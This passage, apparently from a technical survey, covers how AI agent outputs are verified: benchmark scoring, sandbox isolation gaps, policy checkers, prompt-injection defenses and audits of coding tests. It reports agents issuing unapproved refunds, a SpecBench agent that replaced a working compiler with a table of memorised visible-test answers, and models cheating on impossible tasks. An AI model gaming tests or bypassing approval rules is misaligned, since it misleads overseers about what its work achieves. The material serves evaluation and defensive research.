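| 1003 | 45 dollars | pending, 0 refunded | pending, 0 refunded | **cancelled**, 0 refunded |

The only expected change is that the refunded amount for order 1002 goes from 0 to 640. To check a run, a program copies the table before and after it and lists every cell that differs. In this run it finds two, because the agent first cancelled the wrong order, then found the right one, obtained approval and issued the refund. The agent's last message correctly reports a refund of 640 dollars for order 1002 but leaves out the cancellation. A check that looked up only order 1002 would have accepted the run.

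In another run, the agent issues the refund without asking the manager. The final table matches the expected one in every cell, so comparing states can't catch the violation. The program also has to read the tool log. For every refund above 500 dollars, it looks for an earlier approval of the same order and amount and rejects the run if there is none.

The shop could instead build the rule into the refund tool, so that the tool refuses any large refund without approval. This protects a real shop better, but the final state then no longer shows whether the agent would have followed the rule on its own. Only the tool log would show an attempt to break the rule. τ-bench contains rules of both kinds. Its tools return an error if the agent uses a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags an airline passenger must pay for.

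Comparing the final table with the expected one can reject correct runs or miss unwanted actions. If each row stores the time of its last change, the tables will differ on every run unless the clock is fixed or the program ignores that column. If policy allows a refund either to the customer's card or as store credit, there are two correct final states, and a check that accepts only one will reject some correct runs. If an agent cancels order 1003 and then restores it, the table will look untouched, although the customer may have received a cancellation email. The check would detect this only if it also compared the outgoing mail.

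### Scoring by final state in τ-bench

In τ-bench, the tools are Python functions that read and change a database, and a language model plays the customer from written instructions that the agent can't see. The score multiplies two values:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}.$$

The value $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the reference actions produce, and 0 otherwise. The value $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. It can look up any number of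 records, and the conversation can take any course.

This works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If the instructions don't specify a payment method, for example, the simulated customer may choose a different card on each run. Yao and colleagues revised each set of instructions until they found no such ambiguity. Real customers are often less precise, and some experiments on unstated assumptions deliberately remove information to study how agents respond.

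Yao and colleagues point out that a run can get full marks even if the agent breaks the rules. Shop policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but the final database is the same whether or not the agent asked for it. The search for required figures is also crude, because an agent could pass it by mentioning both amounts, even if it attached each to the wrong option.

### One success or success every time

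Researchers who test code generation often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. This makes sense when tests can pick out the working program. A customer-service agent has to get each customer's request right the first time, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. For an agent that succeeds on 70% of independent attempts, the two measures at $k = 3$ are

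$$\text{pass@3} = 1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3\%, \qquad \text{pass}^3 = 0.7^3 = 34.3\%.$$

In practice, nobody knows the true success rate. If a tester runs a task $n$ times and $c$ runs succeed, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The second formula gives the share of all groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With 7 successes in 10 runs, 35 of the 120 groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is about 29%. Cubing the observed 70% would give 34%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

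A benchmark averages these values over its tasks, so the result depends on how the successes are spread across them. The 34.3% applies if the agent has a 70% chance on every task. If it always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the others, pass^3 and pass@3 are both 70%. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the 2024 experiments, succeeded on about 61% of shop tasks in a single run and on about 25% in all eight runs. With a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 2% of tasks. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time and others much less reliably.

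### Environments run by code or by a language model

ToolEmu, which predates τ-bench, uses language models to simulate tools, in order to expose the safety risks that arise when agents use tools wrongly. To test an agent with a banking tool, a tester can describe the tool in words and have a model generate a plausible response to each call. Testers can cover many tools quickly this way, and mistakes have no real consequences. But the model may confirm a refund for an order that doesn't exist, or a later response may omit a transfer reported earlier. If the generated responses are the only record of the bank account, there is also no database to compare at the end, so a person or a model judge has to decide from the transcript what happened.

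τ-bench uses a language model only for the customer. The same tool call on the same database always has the same effect, while the conversation can vary. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds a telecommunications setting in which, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it, the simulated user can also call tools. This resembles technical support, where a customer changes settings on their own phone while the agent changes the account. It also means that a mistake by the simulated user can spoil the final state.

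Feng and colleagues went further towards real software by hosting complete email, code-hosting and payment programs themselves. Language models still write the starting situations and simulate the user.

The simulated person is part of the environment, so changing the model that plays this role changes the test. Yao and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as the customer, while *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Differences between their scores may therefore come from the customer model as well as the agent.

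### What a simulated service hides

The shop in τ-bench is simpler than a real one. An agent can exchange or return each delivered order only once, and the database changes only when the agent acts. In a real shop, an item may sell out while the customer is deciding, or a colleague may already be handling the same complaint.

Service failures can matter even more. Suppose a payment system transfers a refund but its confirmation never arrives. An agent that tries again may refund the customer twice. A simulated service that always responds never creates this situation, so an agent with this fault would pass every run. To find the fault, a tester has to make the simulated service fail on purpose. A self-hosted payment program has a similar limitation, since no bank behind it could reject a transfer two days later.

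*When Interfaces Speak* tests its benchmark by running each query tool on the stored records and each action tool on inputs taken from those queries. It checks that every action obeys the written rules and changes the database as intended. These tests can show that the environment is consistent with its own rules, but a real company's rules may differ.

A passed run is evidence of how the agent behaves when services respond as the simulated ones do. How well that predicts its behaviour elsewhere depends on which real conditions the environment reproduces, and a final-state check can't measure this.

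### When isolation fails

In 2026, AI agents reached real systems during some evaluations when isolation failed. Isolation can also be missing from the start without anyone noticing. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, runs agents in jobs that it calls flows. Its sandbox checks every network request against a list of allowed domains and limits which files a flow can read or change. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the sandbox works only if the machine image includes a particular program and the job has sufficient privileges. If either is missing, by default the flow still runs, with a warning in the job log but without the network rules, so the agent can reach anything that its host machine can.

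GitLab warns, "A flow can run fine and still be unprotected." The finished code may pass all its tests even if the agent wrote it outside a sandbox, because the tests examine only the code. An administrator can require the job to fail if the sandbox doesn't start, but this doesn't guarantee protection. The requirement only checks for a command with a particular name, and a project that supplies its own machine image can give that name to any program.

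A working sandbox can still allow more than its owner intended. InfoQ (2026) points out that a sandbox may block most connections but still let the agent reach package registries, source-control systems and internal services. GitLab's optional list of more than a hundred domains for common development tools is off by default, and GitLab warns that someone could use these domains to send data out.

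The owner therefore has to test the isolation separately from the agent's work. GitLab describes a flow that does this by printing evidence of what the sandbox enforces. It also recommends restricting outbound traffic where the jobs run, for example with a firewall on the host machine. This limits what an agent can reach even if the sandbox never starts.

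## How a verification layer decides what to accept

A sandbox run leaves evidence about an agent's output, such as test results, a tool log and a final database state. A verification layer uses this evidence to decide whether to accept the output, send it back for another attempt or give up.

### The order of checks

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's invoice and proposes an entry for the company's accounts. A verification layer can check the entry in five stages:

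1. Format and types: the amount must be a number, and the due date must be a real date.
2. Policy rules: the supplier must be on the company's approved list.
3. Execution: the layer makes the entry in a copy of the accounts and confirms that nothing else changed.
4. Evidence lookup: the layer searches the invoice for the amount.
5. Model judge: a language model reads a note on the invoice and decides whether it disputes the charge.

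*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence lookup of this kind from the software company FlowX.AI. A program looks in the document for the exact value, a close match, or a value near a label such as "Total:". It also checks whether the line items add up to the stated total. An amount that appears nowhere in the invoice counts against the entry, regardless of the model's confidence. The paper describes a design, and the figures in its example are illustrative.

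If the first four stages are ordinary programs without side effects, their order doesn't change which outputs pass all of them, but it does change the cost and the risk. Format checks use almost no compute and stop malformed output from crashing later stages. Policy rules come before execution so that a forbidden action never runs. The model judge comes last because every call takes time and money. In a theoretical model from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the verifier and the retry draw on the same budget as the agent's own work, so a check can be a net loss.

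A judge that must always answer can also reject a lot of correct work. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a language model judged whether 206 programs met their specifications. It accepted only 2 of the 103 incorrect programs but rejected 56 of the 103 correct ones, so 72% of its verdicts were right. A verifier that abstained when it couldn't back its verdict with a proof was right on 92% of the verdicts it gave.

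The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
decide(task):
    reason = none
    repeat at most 3 times:
        output = agent(task, reason)
        verdict, reason = check(output)
        if verdict is PASS:    return ACCEPT, output
        if verdict is UNKNOWN: return ABSTAIN, reason
    return ABSTAIN, reason

check(output):
    for stage in [format, policy, execution, evidence]:
        verdict, reason = stage(output)   # a crash or timeout gives UNKNOWN
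        if verdict is not PASS: return verdict, reason
    if a question remains that no program can settle:
        return judge(question, output)    # PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN
    return PASS, none
```

When the layer rejects an output, it tells the agent why, but the agent can't overrule the rejection. After three failed attempts, the caller gets an abstention with the reason for the last rejection, not the least bad output. If a tool call would have real effects, the layer has to check it before it runs, because rejecting the final answer doesn't reverse a payment that has already been made.

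### VReAct's four conditions

Many agents follow a design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The same model also decides when its results are good enough. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose taking this last decision away from the model. They count a check as verification only if it meets four conditions:

- It is external. The verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the output.
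- It is binding. The program that controls the run enforces the verdict, so the agent can't treat it as advice.
- It belongs to one level of the specification, so a rejection shows where the fault arose.
- It is bounded. Each level has a fixed number of rejections, and when they run out, the run ends with an abstention that names the level.

VReAct has three levels of checks, based on the V-model in software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. An acceptance check compares the final answer with the original request. An integration check compares the combined intermediate results with the plan. A unit check compares one result with the step that required it.

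Afoud and Wu give the example of a bug that makes timestamps lose their time zone. The plan to fix it changes two files. Each edit passes its own unit checks, but together they break three older tests, so the integration check rejects the combination. The controlling program then returns to the plan and repeats only the edits that depend on the faulty part.

At every level, deterministic checks run first, and a model judge evaluates only the outputs that pass. In the pilot, seven deterministic checks on answers test, among other things, whether the answer is empty and whether it has the right type. For example, the answer to a question that begins with "Who" must be a person or an organization. The judge then decides whether the evidence supports the answer. Because the two kinds of check run separately, Afoud and Wu can record which one caused each correction and what it cost.

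### Four steps that each passed

One question in the pilot asks for the son of an Italian navigator. This navigator explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The right answer is Sebastian Cabot. In one run, the agent made a plan with four steps:

| Step | What the agent had to find | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The region where Esparza was born | Guadalajara, Jalisco, Mexico (right) |
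| 2 | The navigator father of a person whose name is linked to that region | Giovanni Battista Caviglia (wrong) |
| 3 | The explorer of the east coast of the "region" found in step 2 | James Cook (wrong) |
| 4 | The navigator with the name found in step 3 | No answer |

The results of the first three steps passed every unit check. Each result was non-empty, had the right type and appeared in a paragraph the agent had retrieved. The acceptance check never ran because the agent never reached a final answer.

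The plan was faulty because step 2 produced a person, but step 3 needed a region. An integration check could have compared the two types and rejected the chain without calling a model. The pilot didn't include integration checks, and none of the versions it tested solved this question in any run.

### What the pilot found

In their pilot, Afoud and Wu ran five versions of an agent a total of 47 times, all using the same 8-billion-parameter model. They took five questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require several facts in sequence. Each question came with up to 20 paragraphs, most of them distractions.

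| Version | Runs | Right answer | Declined to answer | Stopped from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Deterministic checks, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Deterministic checks and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Deterministic checks, a planner and model judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two unverified versions answered none of their ten questions. Half of their runs ended at a 12-step limit. When Afoud and Wu removed the limit, the agents called the same tool repeatedly until the model's provider cut them off. The verified version without a planner answered eight of ten and abstained on the other two. Its second pass through the five questions reproduced the first exactly, so the eight right answers cover only four different questions.

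Adding a planner made the verified agent much worse. Four subtasks had to share 12 steps, three each, and one early mistake spoiled everything after it. The version with judges did better only because its plan judge rejected all five plans for not guaranteeing what a search would return, which no plan can do. The program then fell back to answering the question without a plan, and all four right answers came from these runs.

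The deterministic checks made eight of the nine corrections, and a model judge made one. Afoud and Wu count a correction when a rejected answer leads to a different answer that then passes, so the new answer may still be wrong. The judge's correction came from catching an agent that submitted a placeholder instead of an answer, which a deterministic check could detect with three lines of code. Afoud and Wu recommend running judges during development and writing code to replace them for the errors they catch repeatedly.

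The pilot was too small for statistical conclusions, with only five questions and one model. The verified versions also had loop controls that the unverified ones lacked. These controls return a stored result with a warning when a tool call is repeated, end a run after too many unreadable outputs, and shorten long tool results. The warning about repeated calls might have prevented the endless loops on its own, so the pilot can't show how much the checks contributed.

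Afoud and Wu designed the pilot to study silent errors, which are wrong answers that look like successes. No version produced any, so their hypothesis about these errors remains untested. In informal runs with larger models, plain agents gave fluent wrong answers. The answer judge rejected some of these answers that the deterministic checks had passed.

### Rules in formal logic

A program can enforce a policy only if someone has put the policy into an exact form. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, describe a product from Amazon's cloud business AWS that translates policy documents into logical formulas. One of their examples is a mortgage rule. A customer who pays less than 20% of the price up front can't have a conventional mortgage:

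```
(=> (< downPaymentPercentage 20.0)
    (not (= mortgageType CONVENTIONAL)))
```

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer with $30,000 that they qualify for a conventional mortgage on a $350,000 house, and the verification layer has a rule that conventional mortgages require a down payment of at least 20%. A language model first translates the chatbot's answer into values for the down payment, the price and the mortgage type. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then checks these values against the rule. The down payment is 30,000/350,000, or 8.57%, so the mortgage can't be conventional under the rule. This contradicts the chatbot's answer, so the solver reports the answer as invalid and names the rule.

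The same logic can decide whether an agent may act. The refund policy in the earlier example becomes

$$\text{amount} > 500 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{approved}.$$

For a refund of 640 dollars without approval, the left side is true and the right side is false, so the formula is false and the program rejects the call. The program doesn't need a solver for this because it already has both values. A solver is more useful before deployment, when it can search all possible calls for mistakes in the policy. AWS analyzes policies written in its Cedar language this way to find rules that permit everything, deny everything or have no effect.

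Some rules depend on what happened earlier. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes allowed sequences of tool calls, and a new call may run only if it continues one of them. *Tether* (2026) uses Lean to prove properties of a policy for sequences of any length, for example that secret data never reaches the agent. These proofs don't establish that the stated properties are enough. *ToolGuardian* (2026) likewise describes its rules as an executable specification, not a proof that the policy is complete.

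### Errors in translation

The solver can reach a wrong verdict if it receives wrong values. If the language model in the mortgage example misread the down payment as 80,000 dollars, the solver would compute 22.9% and find no violation. AWS has several models translate the same text and returns "ambiguous" when they disagree, but models can make the same mistake. A wrong translation can also lead to the right verdict by chance, as *LEANGUARD* (2026) notes in its review of related work, so checking verdicts alone won't reveal every error.

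AWS claims "up to 99 percent verification accuracy", based on a test in which over 99% of the answers the system marked as valid were correct. This result doesn't show how many correct answers the system failed to mark as valid. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) gives a similar figure for ARC, a system with the same two steps, but takes it from the developers' own paper, so neither figure is an independent measurement.

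In a related system called Progent, a language model writes rules for each task and a program enforces them. Its developers reported that these rules cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in data the agent reads. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports an outside test of Progent's public code on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using a different model. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks dropped from 79.2% to 62.5%. Because the model and tasks differ, this doesn't refute the original figure. Yu and colleagues also have a competing system, which cut attack success to 0% in the same test.

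NOMOS uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules before deployment. The model produced 79 candidate rules from τ²-bench's airline policy, and 37% of them had structural defects. Of the 53 candidate rules from the shop policy, 13% had such defects. One shop rule blocked every tool until the customer had been identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past it. NOMOS finds these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. In a separate test without these comparisons, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

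Other mistakes produce a rule that runs but doesn't match the policy. A telecommunications policy required an agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to recorded conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

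A mistake in an airline rule was harder to catch. The policy bars customers from modifying basic-economy flights but lets them upgrade the cabin on those flights. The compiled rule blocked both. Yu and colleagues also wrote reference rules by hand to measure violations, and these contained the same mistake, so the two sets agreed on every refused airline call. The researchers discovered the false refusals only when they went back to the transcripts after a model judge had flagged those calls.

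### When information is missing

A verification layer fails closed if it refuses when information is missing or a check breaks, and fails open if it accepts. Cedar fails closed. It refuses any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it.

The wording of a rule can determine whether an action is blocked or allowed when information is missing. If there is no record of the manager's decision on a refund, the rule "refuse unless the manager has approved" blocks the refund, while "refuse if the manager has objected" lets it through. NOMOS prefers the first form for approvals and confirmations. It also accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so if an attacker gets the agent to claim that the user has approved a payment, the claim doesn't count.

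Failing closed can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one NOMOS rule checked for an input that the tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. Replacing it with a broader rule reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but also cut the agent's success on legitimate tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

Some designers make their checks fail open so that a bug in a check can't block legitimate work. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built checks that run before each change to a database. If a check crashes, the change goes ahead. AWS's checks on chatbot answers report what they find without blocking anything, and the customer's software determines what happens next. By Afoud and Wu's definition, such a verdict is binding only if that software enforces it.

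### Stopping the agent or improving it

Afoud and Wu argue that stopping an agent for a stated reason is useful in itself, even if a layer that can only refuse outputs doesn't make the agent any better. A program that receives an abstention can pass the task to a person or try another method, but a plausible wrong answer gives it no reason to do either. Their pilot can't test this argument, because the unverified agents never gave a wrong answer.

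Reddy and colleagues provide better evidence from τ²-bench's airline tasks. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. An operator who wanted to retry the failed runs could not have identified them.

Four deterministic checks gave the agent a reason for each refusal and let it try something else. Its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a replication with 750. On tasks where a check intervened at least once, the rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance. Almost all of the gain came from one check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it intervened. Another check was right only 5% of the time.

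The gain from extra checks depends on tools that don't block forbidden requests themselves. In τ²-bench's retail domain, the tools enforce more of the rules, and Reddy and colleagues found that extra checks added little.

Yu and colleagues tested the objection more directly by counting how often the agent acted. With NOMOS in place, the number of database changes fell from 353 to 116, and the share that broke an airline rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. They also checked whether the agent still did its job. The share of runs that completed the task without breaking any of the measured rules rose from 32.4% to 47.6%.

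But doing nothing is often the right result in these airline tasks. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, NOMOS raised success from 22.8% to 46.8% of 250 runs, but the agent made only 28 changes to the database in total, so at least 89 of its 117 successes must have left the database untouched. This shows that the rules prevented harmful changes, but gives much less evidence about whether they help an agent make changes that customers are entitled to.

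The shop tasks are a better test of that, because the agent made almost as many changes with NOMOS as without it. Violations fell from 188 to 40, and overall success stayed about the same. The share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 41.0% to 47.8% if the policy is read as requiring the customer to confirm each change separately. If one confirmation can cover several announced changes, the share barely changed, from 47.1% to 47.8%.

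Success on legitimate work can fall much further when that work looks like an attack. Some AgentDojo tasks ask the agent to act on names or accounts that it finds in a document, and the attacks work the same way. On one group of tasks, NOMOS lowered the success rate on legitimate work by 76 percentage points.

### Separating checks from retries

An agent usually tries again after a refusal, so these results combine the effect of the check with that of the new attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) separated the two. Its simulated tools sometimes carried out an action but returned an error, as in the earlier example of a refund without a confirmation. The agent had to create a customer account and send exactly one welcome message.

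| After an unclear result, the agent | Task succeeded | Repeated an action |
|---|---|---|
| retries without checking | about 58% | about 42% |
| checks the real state but never retries | about 80% | 20% |
| checks, then retries only if the action is missing | about 72% | about 28% |

Checking alone did at least as well as checking and retrying. Mansoor and colleagues consider the results comparable and conclude that the check accounts for most of the gain. Retrying can repair a real failure, but it also creates another chance to send the same message twice. Their check can return "unknown" as well as true or false, because a change may take time to appear. If it returns "unknown", the program waits and checks again before it repeats anything. The comparison covers one task in a simulator, with checks the researchers wrote by hand for that task.

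*ExecuGraph* (2026) tested a system that writes server software, varying the number of retries while keeping the checks the same. The system solved 22 of 30 tasks (73.3%) with no retries and 23 (76.7%) with up to two.

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compared several rules for when an agent should try again or abstain, each on 60 mathematics problems. The best rules solved one more problem than a single attempt did. Even with random sampling turned off, the model didn't always give the same answer to the same request, so a single round of runs can't show whether such a small gain is real.

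## Experiments and audits of test suites as judges of code

A coding benchmark accepts a program that passes its tests and rejects one that fails. Some researchers have run extra tests on accepted programs to see how many were faulty, and others have read the tests that rejected programs had failed to see whether a correct program could have passed them.

### More tests for the same task

HumanEval has only about eight tests per problem. In 2023, Liu, Xia and colleagues published EvalPlus, which generates more. Yu, Zhu and colleagues explain in *UTBoost* (2025) that EvalPlus alters existing test inputs in ways that fit their type, for instance by removing or repeating a random item in a list. Suppose a function should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. A program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last item is right for 3, 1, 2. Repeating the 3 exposes the fault,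 because the program then returns 3 instead of 2. Iyengar's results for HumanEval showed that small suites can miss many faults like this.

The method doesn't work on SWE-bench, where a fix may touch several files and a useful test has to import the right parts of a large project. UTBoost instead uses the language model GPT-4o to write the tests. The model reads the issue, the existing tests and a list of the project's files, then chooses the files, functions and lines where a new test should go. UTBoost runs each new test on two versions of the project, one with the human fix and the other with an agent's patch that passed the original tests. If the results differ, two researchers read the test and both patches and decide whether the original tests missed a fault.

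One issue called for the plotting library seaborn to fit a curve to data with missing values. An agent's patch deleted the missing values from the x and y lists separately and stopped with an error if the lists then differed in length. It passed the original test, in which both x and y had missing values, but failed a new one in which only x did.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues applied the method to agents' patches from the public leaderboards of two SWE-bench subsets, Verified (500 tasks) and Lite (300 tasks). They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, including 26 in Verified, even though 93 developers had screened that subset. Of the 584 accepted patches for those 26 tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. In Lite, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages cover only tasks with weak tests, so the share of wrong patches on the whole benchmark is much lower.

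A faulty log parser let through almost as many wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified as the missing tests did. SWE-bench determines test results by searching a printed log for test names, and its parser sometimes misread entries that ran over two lines. In one task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Correcting the parser showed that 79 accepted patches on Verified were wrong. The researchers overturned 169 accepted patches on Verified and 176 on Lite after fixing both problems.

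The effect on any one leading agent was modest. Seven patches from Amazon's coding agent, which ranked first on Verified, no longer passed, lowering its score from 55.0% to 53.6% and tying it with the second-place agent. But UTBoost can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, and it finds a fault only if GPT-4o writes a test that exposes it, so the number of wrong patches may be higher.

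### Patches that behave differently from the human fix

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined all 877 accepted patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. Wang and colleagues first ran every existing test file, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. One of them changed how the web framework Django encodes session data in an older format, and the result no longer matched Django's own decoder.

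They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs the project's existing tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. From these, it chooses to test the functions that the existing tests call directly, because developers usually have definite expectations about those. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch to discard flaky ones. PatchDiff found different behaviour in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

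A patch that behaves differently from the human fix can still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what the program should do. In one of these cases, the only request in the issue was to fix an error that occurred when a program saved a chart. The agent's patch fixed the error, but a reloaded chart loses its canvas (the object that draws it), while the human fix keeps the canvas available.

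Half of the 22 wrong patches met the request but broke something else. For example, a bug in the mathematics library SymPy made it report imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent's patch switched off the check in the affected mode, so the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. In 21 of the 77 inspected patches, the difference from the human fix came from an extra change, while only 4 patches lacked a change that the human fix contained. Extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

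Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by just over six percentage points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as right. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from vague issues, and more tests won't reduce it until somebody decides what the program should do.

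An earlier manual check, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), found more faults in the work of a single agent based on GPT-4. It classified 12.5% of the agent's accepted fixes on Verified as wrong and another 9.8% as incomplete. The paper also reports that the agent's score falls from 22.4% to 10.0% without suspicious fixes, but these include fixes for issues whose text contained the solution. All these studies measure only whether a patch works, and maintainers may still reject a working patch.

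### Hidden tests that combine features

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, but developers often give an agent the tests and let it work until they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a pass can be trusted in that situation. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a complete program from a written specification. The programs range from a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines of code in the researchers' reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

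Each task has an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden tests. The agent can run the visible tests any number of times, and each covers a single feature. The hidden tests combine these features. For a SQL database, one visible test joins two tables, another groups rows and a third filters groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The reference program passes both suites, and the agent can read in the specification that people will use the features together.

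Zhao and colleagues measure the difference between the two pass rates,

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

and call it the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. These programs show how different the causes of a gap can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
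| C compiler, early in a run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Table of stored results, selected in the same run | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler developed with a different test suite | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The table of stored results is the extreme case from the discussion of statistical testing. The agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines. It later produced a 2,900-line table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their known results. The program that chose between versions compared only their visible scores, so it kept the table and dropped the compiler.

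The SQL database is more typical. The agent wrote separate code for joining, grouping and filtering, and each part worked when a query used only that feature. But the parts didn't share information about which tables and columns were in use. When a query joined employees with departments and then grouped by a column from the departments table, the grouping code couldn't find the column. Single-feature tests can't reveal this fault, because a program can pass them without sharing this information between its parts.

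The number of possible feature combinations also grows faster than the number of features. A program with 20 features has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, so a suite with a few tests for each feature leaves nearly all of these combinations untested. Larger programs have more features to combine, which may explain why Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps on larger tasks.

The experiment comprised about 2,000 runs with three coding agents and several models. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks with a reference program under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those above 25,000 lines. For each tenfold increase in size, the 90th percentile of the gap (the value that one run in ten exceeds) rose by about 27 points. This figure describes the bad runs rather than the typical ones. Size is a rough predictor of the gap, accounting for about a fifth of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.21).

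Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, so those tests barely distinguished between them. On the hidden tests, models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did better and so had smaller gaps. Even the strongest models had a gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points with each of three methods for generating and selecting versions of the program.

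More attempts didn't reliably help, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as the agents kept working. An earlier version of the study found a similar pattern in code for graphics chips. The agents could measure how fast each piece of code ran on its own, while the researchers measured the speed of a whole training job that used it. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap may not involve cheating, since speeding up one small part may not noticeably speed up the whole job.

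In that version, Zhao and colleagues also had agents review their own work for reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. This reduced the share of visible gains that came without real gains from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-chip tasks. On a second set of problems, about designing algorithms, the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8%.

A gap between scores on visible and hidden tests can arise because an agent fits its code to the tests it can see, or because the hidden tests are harder. To investigate the cause, Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features to the visible suite. The gap for the SQL database fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could make the features work together once it had tests for this. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that the combinations were too difficult for the agents. The term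 "reward hacking" therefore covers many ordinary failures here. The researchers also inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare.

The last compiler in the table, written by Claude Opus 4.6, passed every test in the public suite of more than 900 C programs that its developers had used. It also compiled over 97% of SpecBench's valid combination tests correctly. Nearly all of its gap came from accepting invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The public suite contained only valid programs, so passing it gave no evidence about how the compiler handled invalid ones.

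### When no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures cheating more directly by altering coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Every pass is therefore a false acceptance, and a model's pass rate is its cheating rate. The most capable models of the time cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones.

This does not contradict SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps, because most of SpecBench's gap comes from programs whose parts don't work together, and a stronger model makes fewer such mistakes. When no honest solution exists, greater ability can only help a model find a way past the tests. Switching to a stronger model may therefore reduce design faults in accepted code but increase the chance that the model will exploit a bad test.

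### Correct solutions that fail

SWE-bench takes its tests from the change that originally fixed each issue. Developers wrote these tests to check that change, often after a long discussion, so the tests may depend on decisions that the issue doesn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are optional notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. If a correct patch uses a different name, the test file stops with an error before any test runs.

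Tests can also cover more than the task describes. One SWE-bench task reports a missing result from a SymPy function. The original change fixed this and two other issues, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the reported problem but failed the tests for the other two.

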